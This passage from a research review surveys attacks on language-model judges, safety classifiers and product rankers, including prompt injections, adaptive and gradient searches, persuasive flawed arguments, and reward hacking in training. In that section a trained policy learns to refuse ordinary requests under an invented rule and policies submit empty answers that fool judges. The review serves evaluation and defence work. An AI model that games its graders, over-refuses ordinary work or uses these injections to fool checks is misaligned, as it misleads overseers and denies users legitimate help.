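| Defence | What it does | ASR with the defence | Usefulness kept |
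|---|---|---|---|
| Re-tokenisation | Splits words into unusual fragments before the judge reads them | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | Rejects answers with improbable passages | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Language-model detector | Asks a model whether the answer contains an attack | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects answers whose text is improbable overall | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| StruQ-style formatting | Separates instructions and answers with reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |
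| Delimiters | Puts markers around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Added warning | Warns the judge about manipulation | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the judge's instructions after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |

The three defences that keep the judge most useful give no measurable protection, while the four that reduce attacks also reject or distort a large share of honest work. A school that used the ordinary perplexity filter would refuse to mark more than half of its honest essays.

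Li and colleagues score each defence by averaging the remaining ASR with the loss of usefulness, so a lower score is better. The language-model detector scores best, at 30.3%. But a judge with no defence loses no usefulness, so it would score about 29.9% by the same formula. By this measure, none of the eight defences is better than having no defence. That conclusion depends on giving equal weight to a successful attack and a lost honest answer, and a service that faces many attackers might weigh them differently.

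These figures probably also overstate how well the defences work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers didn't know which defence was running and, unlike the attackers who got past PIGuard, didn't adapt to it.

### Search against a typed decision model

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much a search adds. Its main target was Jev, a typed decision model from TypeSafe. Companies use such models to automate decisions, such as whether a message breaks a rule. The benchmark has 862 questions and twelve kinds of edit.

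For most kinds of edit, a language model proposes 24 versions at a time, and Jev answers each one. If the question has a list of options, the search measures its progress by

loss = (highest probability of any wrong option) − (probability of the correct option)

If Jev gives the correct option a probability of 0.90 and the best wrong option 0.06, the loss is −0.84. An edit that changes these probabilities to 0.70 and 0.25 raises the loss to −0.45. Jev's answer is still correct, but the higher loss shows that the edit helps the attack. The language model is given the earlier edits and their losses before it proposes the next 24. Most attacks that add an argument or a command to the text could use up to 96 queries, and attacks that misspell words could use up to 1,024.

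Hu and colleagues attacked only questions that Jev answered correctly, removed edits that a review found had changed the correct answer, and checked that Jev rarely changes its answer when given the same question again. In a sample of 465 pairs, each combining a question with a kind of edit, the first proposal flipped 13.1% of the correct decisions. The full search flipped 43.2%, more than three times as many. Attacks that finished within the first 24 queries account for 29.0%.

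If each proposal had an independent 13.1% chance of flipping a decision, 24 tries would have flipped about 97% of the decisions, so probably either many decisions are hard to flip or proposals made together tend to fail together. The study doesn't separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of having more attempts. The 13.1% is the success rate of the first proposal, which is an edit written for the particular question, so it isn't the success rate of a fixed list of attacks.

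### Arguments that work as well as commands

Some edits needed hardly any search. The table shows ten of the twelve kinds of edit, with their results on Jev and on eight open models that received the same texts with no further search.

| Edit | ASR on Jev | Median queries per success | Range of ASRs on eight open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to replace the task | 92.0% | 24 | 53–90% |
| Notice imitating an administrator | 86.1% | 24 | 44–88% |
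| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% | 24 | 55–96% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% | 24 | 48–87% |
| Someone else's opinion | 57.5% | 24 | 54–91% |
| Misspellings | 24.1% | 578 | 7–13% |
| Command in the description of a wrong option | 21.1% | 20 | 13–64% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 109 | 3–10% |
| Reworded sentence | 8.0% | 18 | 5–14% |
| Different order of options | 2.4% | 24 | 0–5% |

The success of the flawed arguments is the most worrying result, because they contain no command that a filter could detect. In one example, a customer asks how many virtual cards they can make per day, and Jev has to decide what a complete answer must provide. The correct option is the limit on cards. Hu and colleagues added an argument that the number of cards depends on the customer's balance, so the answer must be the balance. Jev then chose the balance with a confidence of at least 0.96. Excluding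 the few arguments that contained words typical of commands did not change the success rate.

A judge has to weigh the arguments in the text it reads, though unlike an agent, it doesn't need to look for tasks there. The defence can't just tell the judge to ignore arguments in the text, because good essays contain them too. The judge still has to recognise which arguments are bad, and it was already failing to do that.

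Across all methods, the edits flipped 46.3% of correct decisions on Jev and between 34.0% and 51.7% on the open models. Persuasive text usually stayed effective on other models. Misspellings, which took hundreds of queries to find, lost about half their effect or more. They probably exploit details of how Jev reads text, while a bad argument can mislead many models. Hu and colleagues don't report how well the initial proposals, made before the search, worked on the open models, so it isn't clear how much of the search's benefit transferred.

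Two more comparisons tested whether reinforcement learning helps. One model's ASR barely changed after an extra stage of it. Another model's ASR rose by 2.6 points after its developers added both reasoning and reinforcement learning, because it followed injected commands more often. Neither model had been trained to resist attacks.

### When confident answers are wrong

Many services act on a decision automatically if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and send the rest to a person. Hu and colleagues tested a threshold of 0.8 on questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently. Without an attack, 99.4% of Jev's answers stayed above the threshold, and none of them was wrong. Under attack, only 58.7% stayed above it, and 23.5% of those were wrong, so 13.8% of attacked requests (58.7% × 23.5%) would lead to a wrong automatic action.

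The other 41.3% would go to a person. This is safer than acting on them, but an attacker could deliberately create the extra work to overwhelm a moderation team. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced wrong answers to 7.9% of those acted on, but the service could then handle only 37.7% of attacked requests automatically.

The threshold also does worse against the strongest attacks than it does on average. When the text contained a flawed argument, 81.6% of Jev's confident answers were wrong, and a command to replace the task raised this to 98.1%. A service can't use a confidence score to detect an argument that makes the model confident in a wrong answer.

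Hu and colleagues also tried the attack on Agentgateway, open-source software that can use Jev to screen messages before they reach a language model. Agentgateway rejects a message that Jev scores at 2 or more for jailbreaking, on a scale from 0 to 3. A well-known jailbreak scored 2.5. When the researchers added text arguing that the message was only asking for a certain format, it scored about 1.8 and got through in all three trials. This was a transfer attack, because they had found the added text by attacking a similar question in their benchmark. However, they tested several versions on a copy of the filter before choosing the one they reported.

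### Fooling the graders of jailbreaks

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four models as graders for jailbreak studies, using 596 responses that people had labelled for HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. One model was HarmBench's classifier, trained for this job. The other three were small general-purpose models instructed to act as judges.

Even without an attack, the prompted judges missed 35% to 94% of the harmful responses. Gao then took the responses that each judge had correctly called harmful and, without changing the harmful part, added harmless text around it, such as an opening refusal or a claim that the material was educational. At least one of four such additions caused a miss in 57%, 83% and 100% of cases for the three judges, though the last figure comes from only 16 responses. The opening refusal alone worked in 39% to 88% of cases.

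The trained classifier looked far more robust. The same four additions fooled it in only 3.4% of cases. A search through a fixed library of additions, guided by the classifier's probabilities, did little better, succeeding in one of 15 attempts (6.7%).

Gao then used the classifier's public weights to run a gradient search for a 20-token suffix. The search was small, with at most 50 steps and 32 candidates per step. It reversed 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts (70%), and the successful searches took about 21 steps on average. With only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 86%. A longer search might have reversed some of the remaining nine.

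Both searches used feedback from the same classifier, so feedback can't explain the difference. The first search could choose only among ordinary sentences, while the second could use any tokens and follow gradients. A tester who reported only the first search could truthfully say that the classifier had withstood an adaptive attack. The second attack requires the classifier's weights, which anyone can download, and it adds a strange suffix that a person might notice.

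Two people checked 80 of the responses that had fooled a grader and, after settling their disagreements, judged all 80 harmful. In two cases, an opening refusal had misled one of the checkers too. A chatbot that begins by refusing but then gives the harmful answer could therefore look much safer in a study than it is.

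## What if the attacker is a model trained on the evaluator's scores?

A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to fool the judge even though nobody wants it to. Researchers call this reward hacking. Reinforcement learning trains the model (the policy) with the same loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating that attackers used against language-model defences.

The search attack on those defences used up to 800 queries per scenario, while some of the training runs below used more than a million graded answers. Those answers are spread over many questions, so the policy mostly learns tricks that work on all of them.

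### One training update

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give the formula for an answer's "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.

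Suppose a policy gives eight answers to a maths problem, and the judge awards 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". Two answers are correct, five are wrong, and the eighth is only an opening line that promises a solution. The judge approves the two correct answers and, by mistake, the opening line. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the opening line gets the same advantage as each correct answer, (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29, while each rejected answer gets −0.77.

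The algorithm then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage. As a simplification, suppose it multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by e^(0.1·A) and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If the policy's starting probabilities match the proportions in the sample, correct solutions rise from 25% to about 28%, and bare opening lines from 12.5% to about 14%.

Hard questions make this worse. If all seven real attempts fail, the opening line is the only answer that earns a reward. Its advantage is then 2.65, which raises its probability to about 16% in one update. The opening line may also work on every problem, while a correct solution has to be worked out each time. If the policy eventually writes only the opening line, all eight rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't push the policy back towards real solutions.

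### Over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimise against an evaluator's scores before the answers get worse. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one.

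The simplest way to optimise is to draw n answers and keep the one that the small model scores highest. The distance from the original policy, measured as a KL divergence, is then log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The true score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back where it started at d = α/β, although the small model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held at 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

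Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A penalty for moving away from the original policy acted only like stopping training early, since it didn't improve the true score at a given distance from that policy.

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If people have compared M pairs of answers, the gain in true quality is at most roughly

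σ √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the spread in true quality, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The data can say something about at most 2M answers, and the best of m random draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), further optimisation can't add true quality and may exploit the reward model's errors.

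The safe divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so it takes much more data to add a little protection. If p = 0.01, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the safe divergence from 6.9 to 9.2 and the maximum gain by about 15%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for the human, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

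### Language-model judges as the reward

Many developers now use a prompted language model as the judge, often with a rubric (a list of criteria) for each question. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when the bias grows during training while true quality stays flat or falls.

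Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *Rubric Dropout*, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. Constant leniency in GPT-4o-mini would not explain this widening gap, because it would have kept the two curves parallel.

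Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raises the score. In the last third of training, ignoring about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The remedy only slowed the decline in scores. On science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points without it.

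A better judge helps more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge were unanimously rejected by a panel of three frontier models. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and gpt-oss-120b on 92%, so the judges differed by nine points in a static test but by much more when a model was trained on their scores.

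Even the stronger judge couldn't make up for a poor rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Static agreement can also fail to separate good judges from bad ones. Liu and colleagues trained judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, some of which reasoned before scoring. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Yet every policy trained on a judge without reasoning ended up scoring well with that judge and poorly with gpt-oss-120b, while policies trained on the reasoning judges scored well with both.

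When the researchers read the answers, they found that one policy, based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that prohibited them, and add a note praising the refusal. The scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policies had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before jumping, so a shorter run could have missed the problem. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, so the policy had in effect produced an unplanned transfer attack. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated this policy's answers above the baseline's 89.6% of the time, a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 achieved.

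This is also a problem for the other two studies, which measure quality with stronger models. A falling score from a stronger judge is good evidence of reward hacking, but a rising score doesn't rule out reward hacking.

### Ten nearly empty responses

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered their attack when a training run went wrong. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the correct answer to every question and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched. After training, 94% of the policy's responses to new questions were the same short heading with no solution. The judge accepted about 90% of the policy's responses.

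The researchers then made a fixed list of ten such responses: a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English phrases that introduce a solution, and the word "solution" in three other languages. They tried each one on five sets of questions. The false-positive rate is the share of questions on which the judge accepts the empty response.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
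|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The paper's headline figure of "as high as 80%" is therefore the average for the worst judge. These general-purpose models are old, and newer ones may do better.

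Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM to resist the attack. They started with 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 negative examples, each only the first sentence of a model's solution. They made sure none of the ten test responses was among them. The 7-billion-parameter version agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did, so Master-RM's low rates don't come from rejecting everything.

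The added examples explain less of the improvement than the name suggests. Multi-sub RM has the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and was trained on the same 160,000 answers without the extra 20,000. Its average rate was already only 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the base model. The extra examples mainly lowered the worst-case rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Changing the judge's instructions sometimes helped too. When the researchers removed the question, leaving only the response and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on primary-school arithmetic (the GSM8K dataset), but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. They suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and then check their own solution instead of the response.

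### Searching the judge's own continuations

A judge that passes this list may still accept other empty responses. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2026, search for them automatically. They want strings that a policy might plausibly write, so they take them from the judge's own predictions of what comes next:

1. Show the judge model a question, followed by a heading where the solution would go.
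2. Take the 300 most likely next tokens. Extend each one, keep the 200 most likely two-token strings, and continue up to seven tokens, keeping fewer strings each time.
3. Put each string into the normal grading prompt as the entire answer.
4. Compute F = z_No − z_Yes, where z_No and z_Yes are the judge's raw scores for the two verdicts. Keep the string if F is below zero, because the judge then answers "Yes".
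5. Repeat for 50 questions and rank the strings by how many questions they work on.

The search needs the judge's raw scores, but not its gradients or a list of known attacks. It takes 30 to 40 minutes on one GPU for each combination of judge and dataset.

Li and colleagues tested six general-purpose judges on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 judge-dataset combinations, at least one discovered string fooled the judge on more than 90% of questions. The averages for the fixed list of ten were 54% to 72% on three of the datasets and 96.5% on GSM8K.

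This comparison favours the search, because an attack succeeds on a question if any string works, and the search could supply hundreds. For Llama 3.3 70B on competition mathematics (the MATH dataset), all 936 discovered strings together succeeded on 99.9% of questions. The ten that had worked on the most questions succeeded on 61.5%, compared with 68.0% for the fixed list. In that case, the search's advantage came from having more strings rather than better ones. Even so, a single ordinary English word, used as the whole answer, fooled Qwen3-30B on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset.

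Omni-Judge, a model trained to grade mathematics, showed the largest gap. The fixed list fooled it on about 0% of questions, but strings discovered on other models fooled it on 96% to 99.8% of questions in three datasets and 49% in the fourth. The real gap is probably smaller, because when Zhao and colleagues tested the same fixed list, a single response fooled Omni-Judge 49% of the time on MATH. The two papers also report different rates for General-Verifier, near zero in one and up to 87% in the other. It isn't clear why the results differ, but a tester shouldn't treat either judge's near-zero rate as settled.

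Master-RM did much better than the general-purpose judges. Still, the discovered strings fooled it on 2% to 10% of questions, while the fixed list fooled it on almost none.

### When the answer contains more than the string

A real policy usually writes some sort of solution. Li and colleagues therefore also added the strings to the end of a wrong answer, and this worked much less often:

| Judge | Fooled by at least one added string |
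|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.5% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0% |
| Master-RM | 0% |

The two zeros come from 200 questions each, so the true rates could be between 1% and 2%. The zeros also apply only to strings found on other models.

Such a transfer test can be misleading, as it was for General-Verifier. Strings from other models almost never fooled it, even when they were the entire answer. The researchers then wrote ten attacks that imitated the layout of its grading prompt, including a false "correct answer". At least one of the ten worked on 32% of MATH questions, but only 1% of GSM8K questions.

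### Hardening the judge

Li and colleagues also used the discovered strings to train more robust judges. For each judge, they assembled 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in slightly messy wording, labelled "Yes", and half were wrong answers, discovered strings and mixtures of the two, labelled "No". They then trained the judge on these examples using LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights.

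Qwen3-30B's false-positive rate on strings discovered on other model families fell from 98.3% to 0.4%. The same recipe failed on Omni-Judge, where the rate rose from 30.4% to 32.3%, because a few kinds of string dominated its training examples. When the researchers sorted the strings into nine kinds and used each kind equally often, the rate fell to 10.0%. Both hardened judges still accepted almost all correct answers.

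A search with a different random seed produced 3,954 strings that weren't in the first set. They fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B on 10.3% of questions, up from 0.4%, though part of the rise may come from the larger number of strings.

The researchers also ran the search on the hardened judges. None of 807 candidates fooled Qwen3-30B, and none of 50 fooled Omni-Judge. The Omni-Judge result is weak evidence that the hardening worked, because the original Omni-Judge was vulnerable to strings that other models produce, and searching its own continuations had found only 35 working strings, each of which worked on a single question.

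### What happened in training

The most direct test is to train a policy and see whether it finds a weakness. Li and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Each run had 500 steps, and at each step the judge graded four answers to each of four problems, for a total of 8,000 answers. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge approved at least 200 wrong answers.

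| | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrong answers approved per run, median | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Answers that were actually correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

With only ten runs each, the difference between three collapses and none could be chance. A split like that would occur about one time in ten if hardening made no difference. The drop in wrongly approved answers is stronger evidence because it appears in most runs on both datasets.

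The policy mostly used a simpler trick than the search had found: submitting empty answers. These made up 88% of the 13,190 wrong answers that the original judge approved. The hardened judge approved only 74 empty answers in the same number of runs, so the training had protected it against more than the strings used in training.

Even with the hardened judge, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 words on average in two of the ten MATH runs. A larger policy with 7 billion parameters, trained on the original judge, solved more problems and relied less on tricks, but the judge still approved 96 to 191 wrong answers in each of three runs.

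Training against two other judges gave the opposite of what the string tests had suggested. General-Verifier had looked almost immune to the discovered strings, yet all five runs that used it as the reward collapsed. When a solution broke off before giving an answer, General-Verifier made up an answer in its own reasoning and then approved it. Omni-Judge had accepted discovered strings on nearly every MATH question, but training on it didn't lead to a collapse even without hardening, because the small policy never produced the strings that fool it, though a different policy might.

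## How well do fixed tests predict the manipulation of rankers?

Fixed tests don't reliably predict how far a seller can raise a product in a language model's rankings. Two fixed injections fool many rankers more than 90% of the time, which leaves an adaptive attacker little to gain. But in most of these tests, the ranker receives the altered document directly. When one team put documents through a search engine first, a fixed injection got its product recommended only 15% of the time, compared with 40% to 54% for texts that a language model had revised using feedback.

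### How one document changes the order

Suppose a shopper asks for a quiet kettle, and a search system finds five product pages. In pairwise ranking, a language model compares two pages at a time and picks the more relevant one. The computation grows quickly, because there are 10 pairs for five pages and 4,950 for 100. In listwise ranking, the model reads all the pages and writes out the whole order. In setwise ranking, the model picks the most relevant page from a small group, such as four, and a sorting algorithm repeats this with different groups until it has an order.

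Now the seller of kettle E plants an instruction in the kettle's page. In pairwise ranking, the instruction can affect only the four comparisons that include E. If E wins all four, it moves to the top and the other pages each drop one place. In listwise ranking, the model reads the instruction together with all five pages, so the order of the other four may change too. In setwise ranking, the instruction can affect every group that contains E.

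Researchers often report how often the altered document reaches first place. They may also report its change in rank. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, divide the number of places gained by the most that any document could gain:

rank gain = (r_before − r_after) / (L − 1)

where L is the number of documents. Neither number shows how much worse the results are for the shopper. The usual measure of that is nDCG, which adds up the relevance of the results, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides by the total for the best possible order:

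DCG = Σ rel_i / log₂(i + 1), and nDCG = DCG / DCG_best

Suppose A has a relevance of 3, B of 2 and C of 1, while D and E are irrelevant. The order ABCDE has a DCG of 3 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.76, the highest possible. If E moves to first place, the DCG falls to 0 + 3/1.58 + 2/2 + 1/2.32 = 3.32, so nDCG is 3.32/4.76 = 0.70.

| Attacker | New order | First place? | Rank gain | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
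| None | ABCDE | – | – | 1.00 |
| E | EABCD | Yes | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| E, less successfully | AEBCD | No | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| B | BACDE | Yes | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| D and E | DEABC | D only | 0.75 each | 0.58 |

B's attack succeeds by the first-place measure but hardly hurts the shopper, because B was nearly as good as A.

### Two fixed injections

Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, wrote two injections that need no search. One replaces the ranking task with picking out the passage that contains a certain marker. The other keeps the ranking task but changes the criteria so that the marked passage counts as the most relevant. The first has to fit the ranker's answer format, so its author must know something about the system.

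The original tests used passages from two web-search benchmarks, TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020, and always added the injection to a passage the ranker had not put first. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests and extended them to more models and subjects. The table shows the success rates they reported on the 2019 data with the injection at the end of the passage. Most figures come from about 4,000 trials, each with two passages (pairwise) or four (setwise and listwise).

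| Ranker | Pairwise, new task | Pairwise, new criteria | Setwise, new task | Setwise, new criteria | Listwise, new criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.1% | 71.0% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 99.8% |
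| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 5.3% | No valid output |

(The table omits the new-task injection in listwise ranking because the original prompt for it contained an error.)

Testing only the new-criteria injection on Qwen3-8B would have made pairwise ranking look fairly safe, but an attacker who could try both injections would succeed at least 95.7% of the time.

The replication mostly agreed with the original results. However, the new-criteria injection fooled Qwen3-8B in setwise ranking 62% of the time in the original study and 84% in the replication. The researchers suspect that small differences in the software environment caused the gap. A fixed test can therefore give noticeably different results even with the same text and model.

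Larger models were generally easier to fool, perhaps because they follow instructions better, but there were exceptions. For example, the new-criteria injection worked in 75% of pairwise trials on Qwen3-0.6B but in only 3% on the larger Qwen3-1.7B. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The injection's position in the passage also affected its success rate. In setwise ranking, moving the new-criteria injection from the end of the passage to the beginning typically lowered the rate on Qwen3 models by about 20 percentage points. Pairwise ranking was less sensitive to position, although the rate for Qwen3-32B fell from 95% to 58%.

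Flan-T5 was far more resistant than the other models in the table. It is an encoder-decoder model, which reads the whole input in both directions before writing anything, while the others process text from left to right. Averaged over both placements in pairwise and setwise ranking, the two injections succeeded about 3% of the time on Flan-T5-XL, 46% on Gemma 3 4B and 56% on Qwen3-1.7B. This looks promising as a defence, but the study didn't run an adaptive search against Flan-T5. A model that ignores commands may still respond to text that imitates a relevant document. *Led to Mislead* (2026) tested attacks of this kind, which add content to a document instead of commanding the ranker, and reports that a language-model ranker was harder to manipulate than encoder-based ones.

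In their replication, Yin and colleagues measured the harm to searchers by having each model rerank the top 100 results of a keyword search. The injections reduced nDCG for the first ten results from 0.66 to 0.29, averaged over 15 models. The keyword search alone scored 0.51, so searchers would have been better off without the language model. But the researchers had put the injection into every irrelevant document among the 100, a setup they call unrealistic. As with kettles D and E, many attackers do much more damage than one, so these figures are a poor guide to what a single seller could do.

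### Texts found by search

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave Llama 2 the details of ten fictitious coffee machines and a request for an affordable one. They used a gradient search to find a string of tokens to add to the page of a $199 machine that the model almost never recommended. Within 100 steps of the search, the machine was the top recommendation.

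However, the search had always listed the machines in the same order. When the researchers shuffled the list, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of trials and made no difference in nearly all the others. For a cheaper machine, the string lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. When the researchers also shuffled the list during the search, the resulting strings worked much better on shuffled lists. A search can therefore overfit to the test conditions, much as a defence can overfit to known attacks.

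Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, developed a search that also keeps the text readable. It adds one token at a time. For each position, it uses gradients to shortlist 512 tokens, then calculates how each would affect the ranking and the readability of the text. With shuffled lists of products, the average rank of the promoted product ranged from 2.4 to 5.3, depending on the model and the type of product. Kumar and Lakkaraju's method gave average ranks of 5.6 to 6.9, no better than the 5.5 expected by chance in a list of ten. (The researchers calculated the 5.5 and didn't measure ranks without an attack.)

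Texts optimised on Llama 3.1 8B worked about as well on two other small models and slightly less well on a third. On GPT-5.1, a much larger model, the average rank was 5.8, so the attack had no clear effect. This was a transfer test, and a search using GPT-5.1's own rankings might have done better.

Attackers without access to a model's weights can search for injections by trial and error. *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) adapts a jailbreaking method called tree of attacks. The method follows the same loop as the search attacks on language-model defences, but the attacking model writes several variations of each surviving injection. To score an injection, the target model answers a shopper's request twice, and the product's scores from the two answers are averaged.

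The researchers tried to promote the lowest-ranked of eight products in each of 50 categories. On average, the product gained 83% of the possible improvement with GPT-4 Turbo and 96% with Llama 3 70B, both 2024 models. Injections written for GPT-4 Turbo also transferred to an online model from the search company Perplexity, where the product gained 54% of the possible improvement. The researchers gave that model links to the pages, so it didn't have to find them.

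None of these three studies tried a strong fixed injection on the same models, so they can't show how much the search added.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same ranker

Few studies have made this comparison directly. Two from 2026 come closest, and both rely mainly on models with 8 billion parameters.

Nimase and colleagues tested 15 methods on 729 products and other documents, with Llama 3.1 8B as the main ranker. A language model that wrote one persuasive text without feedback moved 7% of the documents to first place, with an average rank gain of 0.053. When the same model wrote texts for a tree-of-attacks search, 24% reached first place and the average gain was 0.179. The search called the ranker about 74 times per document, so some of the improvement may come from extra attempts rather than from learning from feedback.

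Three gradient searches did worse than the single persuasive text, with average gains of 0.013 to 0.031, even though two of them produced texts for every dataset using the ranker's own weights. The searches had used different instructions from those in the test, and access to the weights didn't make up for that difference. A gradient search that used the test's instructions could be much stronger, but the study didn't include one.

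The scoring method also had a large effect. Texts from one gradient method had an average gain of 0.25 when scored with its designers' script and 0.05 with the benchmark's. The scripts differed in formatting, wording and treatment of product order, and the researchers didn't test which difference mattered most. A tester therefore can't compare a fixed attack from one paper with an adaptive attack from another by their published gains alone.

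*GEO-Bench* doesn't include either of the injections by Qian and colleagues, but the second comparison does. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a three-stage shopping system. A retriever picks ten products, a ranker sends the best five to a recommender, and the recommender suggests three to the shopper. Qwen3-8B served as both ranker and recommender. The researchers altered products that the ranker had placed tenth, which would normally never reach the recommender.

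The researchers first tested each altered page as if the retriever had already found it, and then tested it in the whole system. The table shows results averaged over a keyword-based retriever and one that compares meanings. In the two CORE attacks, which come from *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), a language model repeatedly revises a text using the target model's rankings.

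| Attack | Altered page still retrieved | Recommended, retrieval assumed | Recommended, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed new-criteria injection | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| Tree of attacks | 88% | 57% | 40% |
| CORE, written as reviews | 92% | 55% | 47% |
| CORE, written as reasoning | 95% | 50% | 54% |
| Three gradient searches | 71–77% | 1–2% | 1–2% |

The fixed injection adds the same text regardless of the shopper's request, so the page matches the request less well and the retriever often misses it. CORE's reasoning texts repeat the request several times, which helps the retriever find them.

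Testing only the ranker would have led to a different conclusion about adaptation. When retrieval was assumed, the fixed injection had the best average rank, 3.8, compared with 4.1 to 4.6 for the texts that a language model had revised. But in the whole system, the best of the revised texts succeeded more than three times as often as the fixed injection.

Success also depended on the product's starting position. When the product began sixth instead of tenth, the fixed injection succeeded 29% of the time and CORE's reasoning texts about 70%. The study covers one model and one collection of products. It also tested the same texts in both settings, so a search that used feedback from the whole system might succeed more often.

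### When rivals attack too

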